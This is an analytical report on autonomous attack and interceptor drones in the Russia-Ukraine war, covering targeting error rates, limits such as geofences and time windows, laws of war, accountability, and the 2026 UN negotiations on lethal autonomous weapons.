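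The newer forecasts, from 2026, are mostly vaguer. In April, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at ISW, said that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia began its tests in Zaporizhzhia the next month. A drone developer with the call sign Walrus, however, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected more use of it within 18 months, or by about October 2027.

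In April, Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelenskyy's office, reportedly also described such weapons as nearly ready. That fits the Crimean tests, but "nearly ready" is too vague to count as a success or a failure.

| Forecast | Made in | State of things in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov: full autonomy perhaps years away | July 2025 | Tests within about a year; no known mass production in Ukraine |
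| Azhnyuk: possibly thousands of systems by the end of 2026 | Late 2025 | Very unlikely, unless one-click interceptors count |
| Walrus: growing adoption within 18 months | April 2026 | On course, mainly because of Russia |
| Budanov: nearly ready | April 2026 | Too vague to judge |
| Beskrestnov: AI on Shaheds only a matter of time | July 2026 | Reported on jet-powered drones over Kyiv |

Beskrestnov's forecast has been the most accurate so far. He told NV in July, in *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), that Russia would sooner or later move the technology from the Molniya to the Shahed. The forecast was easier to get right because he gave no date, but he had examined the drones himself and was predicting a short step from what he had seen. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* similarly finds that Russia is moving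 gradually towards autonomous decisions, particularly in weapons used close to the fighting.

### When might operators be replaced?

Even if the forecast of thousands of autonomous drones is correct, nearly all operators would keep their jobs. Ukraine budgeted about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska. Five thousand autonomous drones would be less than 0.06 per cent of that total.

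Making autonomous drones reliable is harder than paying for their computers. Adding a $300 computer to each of those 9 million drones would cost $2.7 billion, less than a tenth of the budget. But a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that "fully independent" systems, which search, identify, decide and attack, are still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. Walrus expects the biggest challenge to be the software that combines video, positioning and flight control.

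Ukraine is also buying more fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control. As long as cables protect drones from jamming at short range, brigades have less reason to let software choose targets.

Interceptors will probably be the first drones to lose their operators. They attack machines, they have very little time, and few other things in the sky look like a Shahed. A mistake usually means losing a drone. But Ukrainian helicopter crews hunt Shaheds in the same airspace, so an interceptor that chose its own targets would have to recognise the helicopters every time. Drones that attack fixed military sites and vehicles far behind the front come next, because a pilot can't easily keep a link to a drone at that distance. Pilots who attack people near the front will probably be replaced last, because soldiers from both sides may be a few hundred metres apart there.

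Russia may not follow that order. It has already sent apparently autonomous drones against petrol stations and buildings in cities, where a mistake would not endanger its own soldiers. Interceptors that need no human approval could reach Ukrainian units in 2027, which would be consistent with the evidence, but replacing most FPV pilots by then looks very unlikely.

### Which decisions have moved

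Software has taken over much of the flying, and in some drones it also chooses what to hit within a site that people have selected. In a few tests, it has apparently chosen which vehicle or person in an area to attack. People still decide whether to launch, where to send the drone and what the software should treat as a target.

Once a drone has no link to its operator, no person can call off a strike, and the software will do so only if someone has trained it to recognise a reason to stop, such as a child or a surrendering soldier.

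## How can a drone that decides for itself be kept within limits?

If a drone has no radio link, its crew can't correct it or order it to hold, and it can't report its position or query a vehicle's identification tag before attacking. Any limit on where, when and what the drone attacks has to be in its software before launch, or in the orders that everyone else in the area receives.

### Traffic control without a link

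*Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021), a civil proposal, gives a good idea of which parts of a traffic system would still work in contested airspace. It proposes connecting counter-drone crews to UTM's databases so that the crews stop treating every drone as a threat. When a crew's equipment detects a drone, it checks the drone's broadcast identity against a register, then checks whether the drone has permission to fly there at that time. If the drone broadcasts nothing, the equipment searches for an authorised flight that fits the time and place, and contacts that flight's operator. If no flight fits, the crew may attack at once, depending on its rules.

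A silent drone could pass these checks if its crew had filed its route and it kept to the plan. A gunner who saw an unidentified drone at 14:07 would then find a friendly flight due there at that time. If the drone drifted or ran late, the gunner would find no matching flight.

Shoufan and Alkadi allow for three outcomes when an ordinary drone leaves its permitted area: the operator brings it back, the crew tolerates the violation, or the crew intercepts it after a delay. If an armed drone has no link to an operator, nobody can bring it back, so the crew has to let it fly on or destroy it.

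Autonomous drones can still communicate. In July 2026 the US companies L3Harris and Shield AI tested a system in which one drone detected hostile radio signals and passed the data over a shared network. Software then rerouted other drones around the danger without an operator, RBC-Ukraine reports. Such drones might be easier to coordinate than piloted ones, because they can take a new route immediately. But they need the network to receive that route, so this wouldn't work for drones with no antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia.

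### Limits that a crew can set before launch

The most obvious limit is a boundary that the crew draws on a map, and the software attacks only inside it. This should protect a village 3 kilometres away, but only if the drone estimates its own position correctly. Most small drones rely on GPS alone for such boundaries, according to Sharifi and colleagues. A drone receiving fake GPS signals could attack the village while its software placed it inside the boundary.

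Cameras are harder to deceive, but they aren't exact. If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 200 metres, a crew that wants every attack to fall inside a square 1 kilometre wide has to shrink the permitted area by 200 metres on each side. This leaves a square 600 metres wide, with 36 per cent of the original area, and an error of up to 500 metres would leave no permitted area at all.

Jamming can push long-range drones much further off course. On 23 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, probably during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). Lithuanian radar had not detected it. Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026) reports that another exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia on 7 May and damaged four empty tanks.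 Ukraine said Russian electronic warfare had diverted its drones. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned within a week.

Only a small share of drones strayed like this. Ukraine had launched hundreds towards north-western Russia, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Neither OSW nor Reuters suggests that the stray drones chose their own targets, but drones that did would be more dangerous if they strayed. The Ukrainian company X-Drone trains software to find and hit oil tanks at the end of a long flight, according to *Ukranian Drones*, a reporter's account of 18 months of visits to arms makers and front-line units. If such a drone strayed into Latvia, it could find oil tanks that look just like Russian ones.

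One remedy is to route drones farther from airspace they must not enter. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*.

A time window is more robust than a boundary, because jamming doesn't affect a clock on the drone. Spoofing could affect the clock if the drone took the time from satellites, so it should ignore satellite time after launch. The window mainly prevents attacks based on old information. It also limits how far a drone can stray, since one flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about 8 kilometres in five minutes. But a long-range drone that flies for five hours at 180 kilometres an hour can cover 900 kilometres, so for that drone the window gives no real protection against straying.

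Civilians can still enter the area during the window, because the crew's information becomes outdated while the drone flies and searches. A shorter window reduces this risk, but a headwind may then keep the drone from arriving before the window closes.

The crew can also give the software a list of the types of target it may attack. The drones in the reported 2024 test apparently had no such list, since they had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal. A list works best for large objects that civilians don't own, such as warships or radar vehicles, and works badly for trucks, which both armies and civilians drive.

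Even a correctly recognised vehicle may belong to the drone's own side. *Ukranian Drones* describes a test of a terminal-guidance module by its maker, NORDA Dynamics, in which the pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in and the software offered to lock on to it. He steered away. A drone without a link to its pilot would need another safeguard to keep it from hitting the van.

Whether a list of permitted targets protects civilians also depends on who writes it. Local officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). If they are right, the target list worked as intended and sent drones to civilian sites.

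To protect its own soldiers, an army can close the drone's corridor and search area to friendly forces until the window ends. If the drone navigates by camera and has no link, only the gunners have to hold fire and jammer crews can probably keep jamming, so this corridor is easier to arrange than most. The closure fails if a squad never receives the order, or if soldiers have to enter the area to rescue someone. Their commander can't ask a pilot to turn the drone away, so the only choices are to get the soldiers out or shoot the drone down.

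The last limit is an automatic end to the mission. When the time runs out or the drone leaves its assigned area, the software disarms the warhead and lands the drone, or dives it into a place the crew chose in advance. This would prevent the kind of search Beskrestnov described over Kyiv, which lasts until the fuel runs out.

A drone that fails to detonate can leave explosives behind. In May, a suspected Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania with explosives near the wreckage, Reuters reports. Some of Russia's AI-equipped drones also failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, which let Ukrainian experts study the computers inside, according to Meduza. An army therefore has a good reason not to program a gentle landing, but a drone that dives into the ground can kill people in a city.

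These limits would work better together. The software could keep the warhead disarmed until the clock, the motion sensors and a match with stored pictures all placed the drone inside its box. A drone that had drifted into Latvia would then probably crash without exploding. But more missions would fail, especially when snow or shelling had changed how the ground looked.

### How many of its choices would be wrong?

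Even within the correct area, a small error rate can produce many wrong choices. Suppose an area holds 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. The software recognises 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 950. On average, it selects 47.5 lawful targets and 19 other objects, so about 29 per cent of its choices are wrong.

The general formula appears in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper about systems that flag people as suspects:

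share of choices that are right = sπ ÷ (sπ + q(1 − π))

π is the share of objects in the area that are lawful targets, s is the share of those targets that the software recognises, and q is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. In the table, s stays at 95 per cent and q at 2 per cent, and only π varies.

| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected | Share of choices that are wrong |
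|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68 per cent |
| 50 | 47.5 | 19 | 29 per cent |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 0 per cent |

In the last row, the area holds only military objects that the drone may lawfully attack. Using the same software would therefore be reckless over a town but much safer over an enemy airfield. But a military object isn't always a lawful target. If 20 of the 1,000 objects are friendly vehicles or field ambulances that the software can't tell from the rest, it will select 19 of them. That is as many wrong objects as in the first example, though they make up only 2 per cent of its choices.

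The problem remains if a person makes the choice. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with predicting rare violence, finds that the same limit applies to neural networks and human judgement. If only one object in 100 is a real target, a person or program must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a given target as a given non-target, or most flags will be wrong. The software in the illustration is only 47.5 times as likely.

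Engineers can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose a stricter setting recognises only 70 per cent of the 50 lawful targets and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other objects. It selects 35 targets and about one other object, so fewer than 3 per cent of its choices are wrong. Compared with the looser setting, it misses 12 or 13 more targets and makes 18 fewer mistakes. A commander under attack may not want that trade, and without a link nobody can change the setting after launch.

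### Decoys and mistakes at the front

The invented 2 per cent is hard to replace with a measured figure, because most published rates don't measure how often software flags the wrong thing. Ukraine's 70 per cent figure for its Avengers software is the share of enemy equipment it identifies. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee drone, cited in *Ukranian Drones*, claims that more than 70 per cent of the drone's attacks under terminal guidance are direct hits. A person chooses the targets, so that figure would presumably include direct hits on the wrong building.

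Soldiers' accounts of AI-enhanced weapons are mostly cautious. In 2025, several specialists, including a captain who integrates new technology into Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, described these weapons as brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting called it "still raw, unfinished tech". In an older RFE/RL report, a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology organisation, said drones still had trouble identifying enemy targets correctly. The software has improved since then, but none of these accounts gives an error rate.

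Demonstrations can also make recognition look easier than it is. In the NORDA test, the drone repeatedly caught up with a moving car, but the car was alone and driving slowly in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. The software didn't have to pick out one vehicle in traffic or decide whether it was military.

There seem to be no published counts of how often decoys fool this software in combat. Russia has repainted aircraft and put tyres on their wings, which suggests that its crews expect disguises to work but does not show that the disguises succeed.

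Good decoys could greatly increase the share of wrong choices in this illustration. If 50 of the ordinary objects were instead dummy vehicles that the software flagged as often as real ones, it would select 47.5 real targets, 47.5 decoys and 18 other objects, so 58 per cent of its choices would be wrong. Most of these mistakes would only waste drones, which is why armies use decoys. But a dummy tank beside an occupied house could draw an attack on the people inside.

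### One person watching a sector

The main alternative to letting drones fly without a link is to keep the link and have each person supervise more drones. Ukraine is gradually moving from one operator per interceptor towards one operator for a whole sector, according to InternetUA's summary of a November 2026 interview with Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian specialist in unmanned systems. He describes an operator who sees all incoming targets and decides which interceptors or crews should attack them. Programs such as Ai-Petri go further and assign the weapons automatically, though a person can intervene.

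Dolintse says interceptors should get target locations from radars and other outside sensors instead of searching for targets on their own. This saves time. It is also a useful limit, because an interceptor that goes only to an assigned target is less likely to attack something else on the way.

The larger the attack, the smaller the share of targets the operator can check. If 30 targets arrive in two minutes and each check takes 10 seconds, the operator can check only 12. The other 18 get through if the software needs approval for every strike, or are struck without a check if the software can act unless the operator objects.

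In 10 seconds, an operator can see whether a target is inside a closed area, whether its speed and height fit a Shahed, and whether a friendly flight is due there. Software can make the same comparisons faster. A person is more useful for information that isn't in the database, such as a call just received from a helicopter crew that is off course, but getting this information usually takes longer than 10 seconds.

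It is also unclear how much software helps people tell friend from foe. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people searched images for armed individuals with and without an automatic detector. The detector made no significant difference to how often they overlooked a target. It also did little to stop them from looking directly at an armed person and judging that person harmless. One group improved slightly, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Detectors are much better now, so the study is mainly a reason to test the operator and software together rather than assume that two checks are better than one.

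The operator can use the time better by setting limits for the sector before the attack and then dealing only with doubtful cases. The operator might close one area to interceptors because helicopters are flying there, and allow automatic attacks elsewhere on fast targets coming from Russian territory. If the software settles 27 of the 30 cases under these rules, the operator has 40 seconds for each of the other three. Errors in the rules or the radar data could still make some of the 27 automatic decisions wrong.

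The operator also needs a working link to stop an attack. X-Drone's founder says its software lets pilots cancel attacks on targets the software has selected, but that its quadcopters could hunt soldiers on their own if communications failed. It was unclear in late 2025 whether this had happened. For an interceptor over friendly territory, the safer rule is to abandon the attack when the link fails, which usually means missing one drone. If a strike drone followed the same rule, any jammer that cut the link would end its mission.

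## Should a machine be allowed to decide to kill?

If a drone continues its mission after losing the link to its pilot, software makes choices the pilot would otherwise make. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply to them, and much of the argument is about whether those laws are enough.

### What the laws of war require

The main rules on choosing targets are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States hasn't joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

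| Rule | What it requires | What the person deciding has to know or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects. If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. Spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight | Who or what the target is, and what it is doing now |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage | Who else is nearby, and how much the target matters |
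| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians. Call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | What it is possible to check, and what has changed since launch |
| Weapons review | Before adopting a new weapon, find out whether international law would forbid its use | How the weapon behaves where the army plans to use it |

The treaty places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. On the usual reading, a drone is only a weapon, however advanced its software, so the crew that launches it needs good reason to expect that whatever it attacks will be a lawful target. Judging this ten minutes ahead is much harder in a village than it is for a warship on the open sea.

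Surrender is a hard case for distinction. The Dispatch's *War Machines or Instruments of Peace?* imagines a drone that searches ten square miles for Russian tanks. As it approaches one, a soldier nearby decides to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones in this war because a pilot can see raised hands and call off the attack, but software trained only to recognise tanks will continue the attack.

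Proportionality is the hardest rule to automate, because the value of a target depends on the battle. An ammunition truck on its way to an assault matters more than the same truck broken down in a field, and the difference doesn't show on camera. A commander can avoid this problem by setting a stricter rule, such as attacking only if nobody else is within 50 metres. The law never obliges an army to attack, so a drone that holds back too often doesn't break it. But the software still has to detect the people nearby, and it can't detect anyone inside a house.

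The duty to call off an attack is a problem for any drone without a link to its operator. Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, but a shell lands within a minute or two and doesn't look for something to hit. What the duty requires depends largely on what is "feasible". In an inhabited area, it would be hard to justify using a drone that nobody could stop if the crew could have used a fibre-optic one and kept a pilot watching.

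Weapons reviews suit hardware better than software. Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal that militaries set rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it, but a software update a week later can greatly expand what it can do. If developers retrain a drone's software every two weeks, a full review each time would mean 26 a year. It would be more practical to run a standard test after every update and repeat the full review only when the software gains a new ability, such as recognising people.

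### Survival, and an opponent who will not wait

Danylo Tsvok heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's new Defence Artificial Intelligence Center. In the Associated Press's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, he argues that AI is a matter of survival because Ukraine has to make decisions faster than a larger and richer enemy. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, stresses saving soldiers' lives. He told Kramer that "robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible" and that sensors, drones and automatic gun turrets could replace most frontline infantry.

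Remote control can keep soldiers out of danger without letting software choose the targets. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked a Russian position with dozens of flying and ground drones and no infantry. The Dispatch reports that the pilots worked from several bases, watching live video, and that the Russians abandoned the position. But around 100 soldiers planned, prepared and carried out the assault. Remote control does little about the shortage of soldiers, so that shortage is a stronger argument for autonomy than the soldiers' safety.

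Fedorov also says that drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front. He was speaking as an advocate, but if the figure is roughly right, it weakens the argument that Ukraine needs autonomous weapons to survive. People still choose the targets of nearly all these drones, and Ukraine has been fighting effectively without leaving that choice to software. His best reply would be that fibre-optic control cables have limited range and jamming may get worse.

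Advocates also argue, correctly, that Russia won't wait. It has probably already tested drones in a Ukrainian city that pick their own aiming points. But an army's duties towards civilians don't lapse when its opponent ignores them. Ukraine also has no military reason to copy an attack on a petrol station. It would gain much more from a drone that could find air-defence radars in Crimea, where a pilot can't easily keep a link to the drone and few civilian objects look like a radar.

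Kramer describes Fedorov's position as popular in Ukraine and cites a July 2026 poll in which 72 per cent opposed his dismissal. The poll was about his job, so it doesn't show that respondents want drones to choose whom to kill.

### Ukrainian doubts

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, warned in September 2026 that humanity was gradually losing control of AI in combat and called autonomous drones the "plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal.

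Brovdi's warning deserves attention because his forces would gain most from better drones. It is less useful as a guide to policy because 24 Kanal's short summary of the interview includes no example of lost control and no limit that he would accept. He may want a ban on autonomous attacks on people, a wider ban or just closer supervision.

Some developers have more specific doubts. DevDroid, which makes remotely controlled machine guns, won't let them fire automatically because the software might confuse Ukrainian and Russian soldiers. Despite his enthusiasm, Tsvok told the Associated Press, "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield."

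The best reply to the doubters is that caution can also get soldiers killed, if the army keeps an autonomous drone in storage when it could have stopped an assault on their trench. This is a good argument for letting drones attack armoured vehicles in an area without friendly troops, but a poor one for letting them attack people near a trench, because the drone might hit the soldiers it is supposed to save.

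### The case for new limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has proposed banning those designed to attack people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on where, for how long and in what situations armies use them. It also wants a person to be able to step in.

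In August 2026 Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that machines were close to targeting people on their own, which they called a "moral red line". The two had first called in 2023 for rules by 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Spoljaric took the case to the UN Security Council on 24 November, in a speech the ICRC published as *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026).

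The moral argument against letting machines decide to kill is that someone should recognise the victim as a human being before killing them, and should have to live with the decision. Software that matches a shape to a list does neither. One objection is that most killing in modern war is already impersonal. A gunner who shells a map coordinate rarely sees who dies, and it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a program picked the target.

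That objection is strong against the idea that dignity requires eye contact, but weaker against the demand that a person choose when and where to strike, because the gunner at least decides to hit that place at that moment. An anti-personnel mine is a closer comparison to an autonomous weapon, since it explodes whenever somebody steps on it, and most states have banned such mines.

The mine ban also shows the main weakness of a treaty, that states can stay out or leave. States negotiated it in 1997 outside the usual UN forum, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons might come under the same pressure, and it would be harder to verify, because a banned weapon may differ from a permitted one only in its software. A treaty could still give arms companies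 and armies in member states a common standard, and a soldier who refused to launch an unlawful drone could cite it.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The best argument for relying on existing law is that its rules apply to any weapon. For example, it is already illegal to launch a drone that attacks anything moving in an inhabited town. A ban written around today's machines might also rule out a future weapon that harms fewer civilians than artillery does.

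Most governments at the 2026 talks replied that the drafters of those rules never had automated targeting in mind. A general duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify whether a drone may search for two minutes or two hours, or whether 90 per cent accuracy is enough, so each army can decide for itself in secret. Specific limits would at least let outsiders see when an army had exceeded them.

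The attack in Zaporizhzhia supports both sides to some extent. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it makes a real contribution to the enemy's military effort, for example by fuelling its vehicles, and even then the attacker has to consider the people there. If Russia holds that existing law is enough, its planners should be able to explain how they applied it. But a government that ignores existing law would probably ignore new rules too.

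### Would machines make fewer mistakes than tired operators?

A machine doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, whereas air-defence operators tire quickly during an attack, as Skif pointed out. Suppose a rested operator wrongly approves 1 per cent of the non-targets they look at and a tired one 4 per cent, while software wrongly selects 2 per cent at any hour. The software would then have a lower error rate than the tired operator but a higher one than the rested operator. The army could use the software or, if it had enough operators, change shifts more often.

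These percentages are invented because no published trial seems to compare operators and software on the same combat targets. A fair trial would use images new to both, including decoys, civilians in old military clothing and soldiers trying to surrender. It would also need to test the two working together, since that is the arrangement autonomous drones would replace.

Even if human operators and software had the same average error rate, their mistakes could be distributed very differently. Suppose 1,000 drones each come across the same model of ambulance. If 1,000 operators each have a separate 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a military truck, about 20 ambulances will be hit. If every drone instead runs the same software, and there is a 2 per cent chance that this software can't recognise the ambulance, the average is still 20, but there is a 98 per cent chance that no ambulances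 are hit and a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 are.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that one update corrects the fault in every drone, while an army has to retrain its operators one by one. This is an advantage only if somebody learns about the fault. A drone without a link sends back no video, so the army might keep launching faulty ones for weeks.

Human control doesn't guarantee restraint. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson. The operators watched their victims on video and could have turned the drones away. Software that blocked attacks on unarmed people would have been much better than those operators, but an army that wants to attack civilians has no reason to install it.

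Machines could plausibly make fewer mistakes than humans in narrow tasks, such as telling a Shahed drone from a bird at night, but there is very little evidence that they would do so when deciding whether a person is a lawful target.

### Would nobody be responsible?

The Dispatch lists the pilot, the pilot's commander, the manufacturer and the programmer as people who might be to blame if an autonomous drone commits what looks like a war crime. A soldier in the Khartiia brigade with the call sign Happy told its reporter, "I think the end user will be to blame," meaning whoever gave the drone its commands or taught it.

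A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use, and can owe compensation. Commanders, as Mako notes, also remain legally responsible for the systems they employ. It is harder to say whether a court could convict a particular person, and that depends on the case.

- A crew sends a drone with orders to attack anything that moves into a town full of people. The crew and the commander who gave the order knew what was likely to happen, so the software is no excuse.
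- A crew uses a tested drone in an area that it has good reason to believe is empty of civilians, and the drone hits an ambulance. Probably nobody has committed a crime, because nobody intended the attack or ignored an obvious risk. The same would be true of an artillery crew that made an honest mistake.
- A company knows that its software confuses ambulances with trucks and doesn't tell the army. The company's managers are the most to blame, but they never chose a target, and the laws of war say little about suppliers.

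Autonomy therefore widens an existing gap in accountability. It spreads the relevant knowledge among more people, so that each can honestly say they didn't know enough to foresee the result. Mako warns that an autonomous attack may also leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

Armies could narrow the gap by recording who approved each launch, the search area, the permitted targets and the software version. They could keep this record at the launch site so that the enemy couldn't capture it with the drone. An officer who had to sign for a launch would have good reason to ask how the software had performed in tests. But a junior officer who signs can also become a scapegoat for a fault that only the developers could have found. Happy's rule is fair only if the end user knows what the drone is likely to get wrong.

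### Is a few seconds enough for real judgement?

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he says that operators are under almost constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Operators who correctly agree with the software please everyone, but their objections change nothing even when they are right.

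His criticism fits some kinds of approval much better than others, depending mostly on what the person has learned by the time they decide and whether they could realistically refuse. A pilot who has followed a truck for ten minutes and seen soldiers unload ammunition can decide in a second, because they have already made the judgement. An operator who has five seconds to press a button after first seeing a marked blur is in a far worse position.

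An army can measure whether quick approval by an operator reduces the share of attacks that hit wrong targets. Suppose the software suggests 100 targets and, as in the earlier calculation, 29 of them are wrong. An operator who rejects half of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones approves about 67 right targets and 14 or 15 wrong ones. The share of wrong attacks falls from 29 to 18 per cent, a clear benefit even though the operator has only seconds to decide. The check is worthless if the operator rejects right and wrong targets equally often, because the share then stays at 29 per cent.

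An army could test its operators by inserting known civilian vehicles into training or simulated missions and counting how many the operators approve as targets. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by adding false images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. If the operators approve nearly all the civilian vehicles, calling the system human-controlled would be misleading.

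Hoskins says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. He doesn't conclude that armies should give up such weapons. If he is right about the pressure on operators, his argument counts against relying on fast approval as a safeguard. A government could respond by slowing approval for attacks on people, or by admitting that the software decides and setting limits on that basis.

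### Why shooting at drones is easier to accept

Far fewer people object to software choosing to shoot down an uncrewed drone than to software choosing to kill a person. The drone has no one aboard who could be killed or surrender, and proportionality depends mostly on where the wreckage will fall. A person also has less time to decide, and a hostile drone that gets through may kill someone. Navies have long accepted automatic fire from guns such as the Phalanx, and the ICRC's proposals would restrict such weapons without banning them.

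Interceptor drones account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills in Ukraine, UNITED24 Media reports. Ukraine would gain a lot from making them independent of pilots, and it could do so without letting software attack people. Fedorov expects the war to move towards autonomous drones fighting each other. That would be much better than drones hunting soldiers, as long as the autonomous drones attacked only other drones.

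Autonomous attacks might not stay limited to drones, because much of the technology for attacking people is the same. A camera, a small computer and a program that steers towards a recognised shape can attack a Shahed drone or a person, depending on the training images and the explosive charge. This makes a rule that permits only attacks on drones hard for outsiders to check.

An "uncrewed" ground vehicle may still be carrying people. Ukraine uses ground robots to carry wounded soldiers, the Associated Press reports, and the laws of war protect the wounded. A drone programmed to destroy any ground robot could kill the person lying on it. In the air, the main dangers are that the software will fail to recognise a helicopter and that wreckage will fall on houses. A sensible exception would therefore cover only drones flying in areas that commanders have closed to crewed aircraft, not every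 machine without a driver.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. In September 2026 its members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

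Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's review conference in November should start negotiations on a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the week:

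1. At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

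Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account of the closed meetings is second-hand. But JURIST and Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also report that a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni has a point, because the experts now have a deadline for producing a text. But Russia and the United States can still block it, and even a successful treaty would not apply before about 2029, because governments would have to ratify it. One Ukrainian developer expects armies to use fully autonomous drones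 more widely by late 2027.

Løvold expects states that want firm rules to pursue them outside the CCW, as they did for mines. Russia could not veto an agreement made that way, but it would almost certainly not join it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly also votes on autonomous weapons each year. Its resolutions aren't binding, but no country can veto them. On 6 November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In it, states called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

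Support seems to have risen slightly in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' undated announcement, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, appears to refer to the committee's vote that autumn.

Ukraine has not always been among the supporters. It abstained in the full Assembly's vote on the resolution in December 2024, along with China, India, Israel, Poland and the three Baltic states, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Several of the abstaining countries border Russia or Belarus, and they may have wanted to keep the option of using autonomous weapons.

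### American, Russian and Ukrainian policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Under the 2023 text, a weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from its operator.

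Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons, as long as they fire at objects and not people. Mako mainly objects that "appropriate" remains vague, especially under jamming. In August 2026 he urged the Pentagon to specify when commanders may remove people from the decision. A drone without a link can't receive human input, so under the directive it would have to stop.

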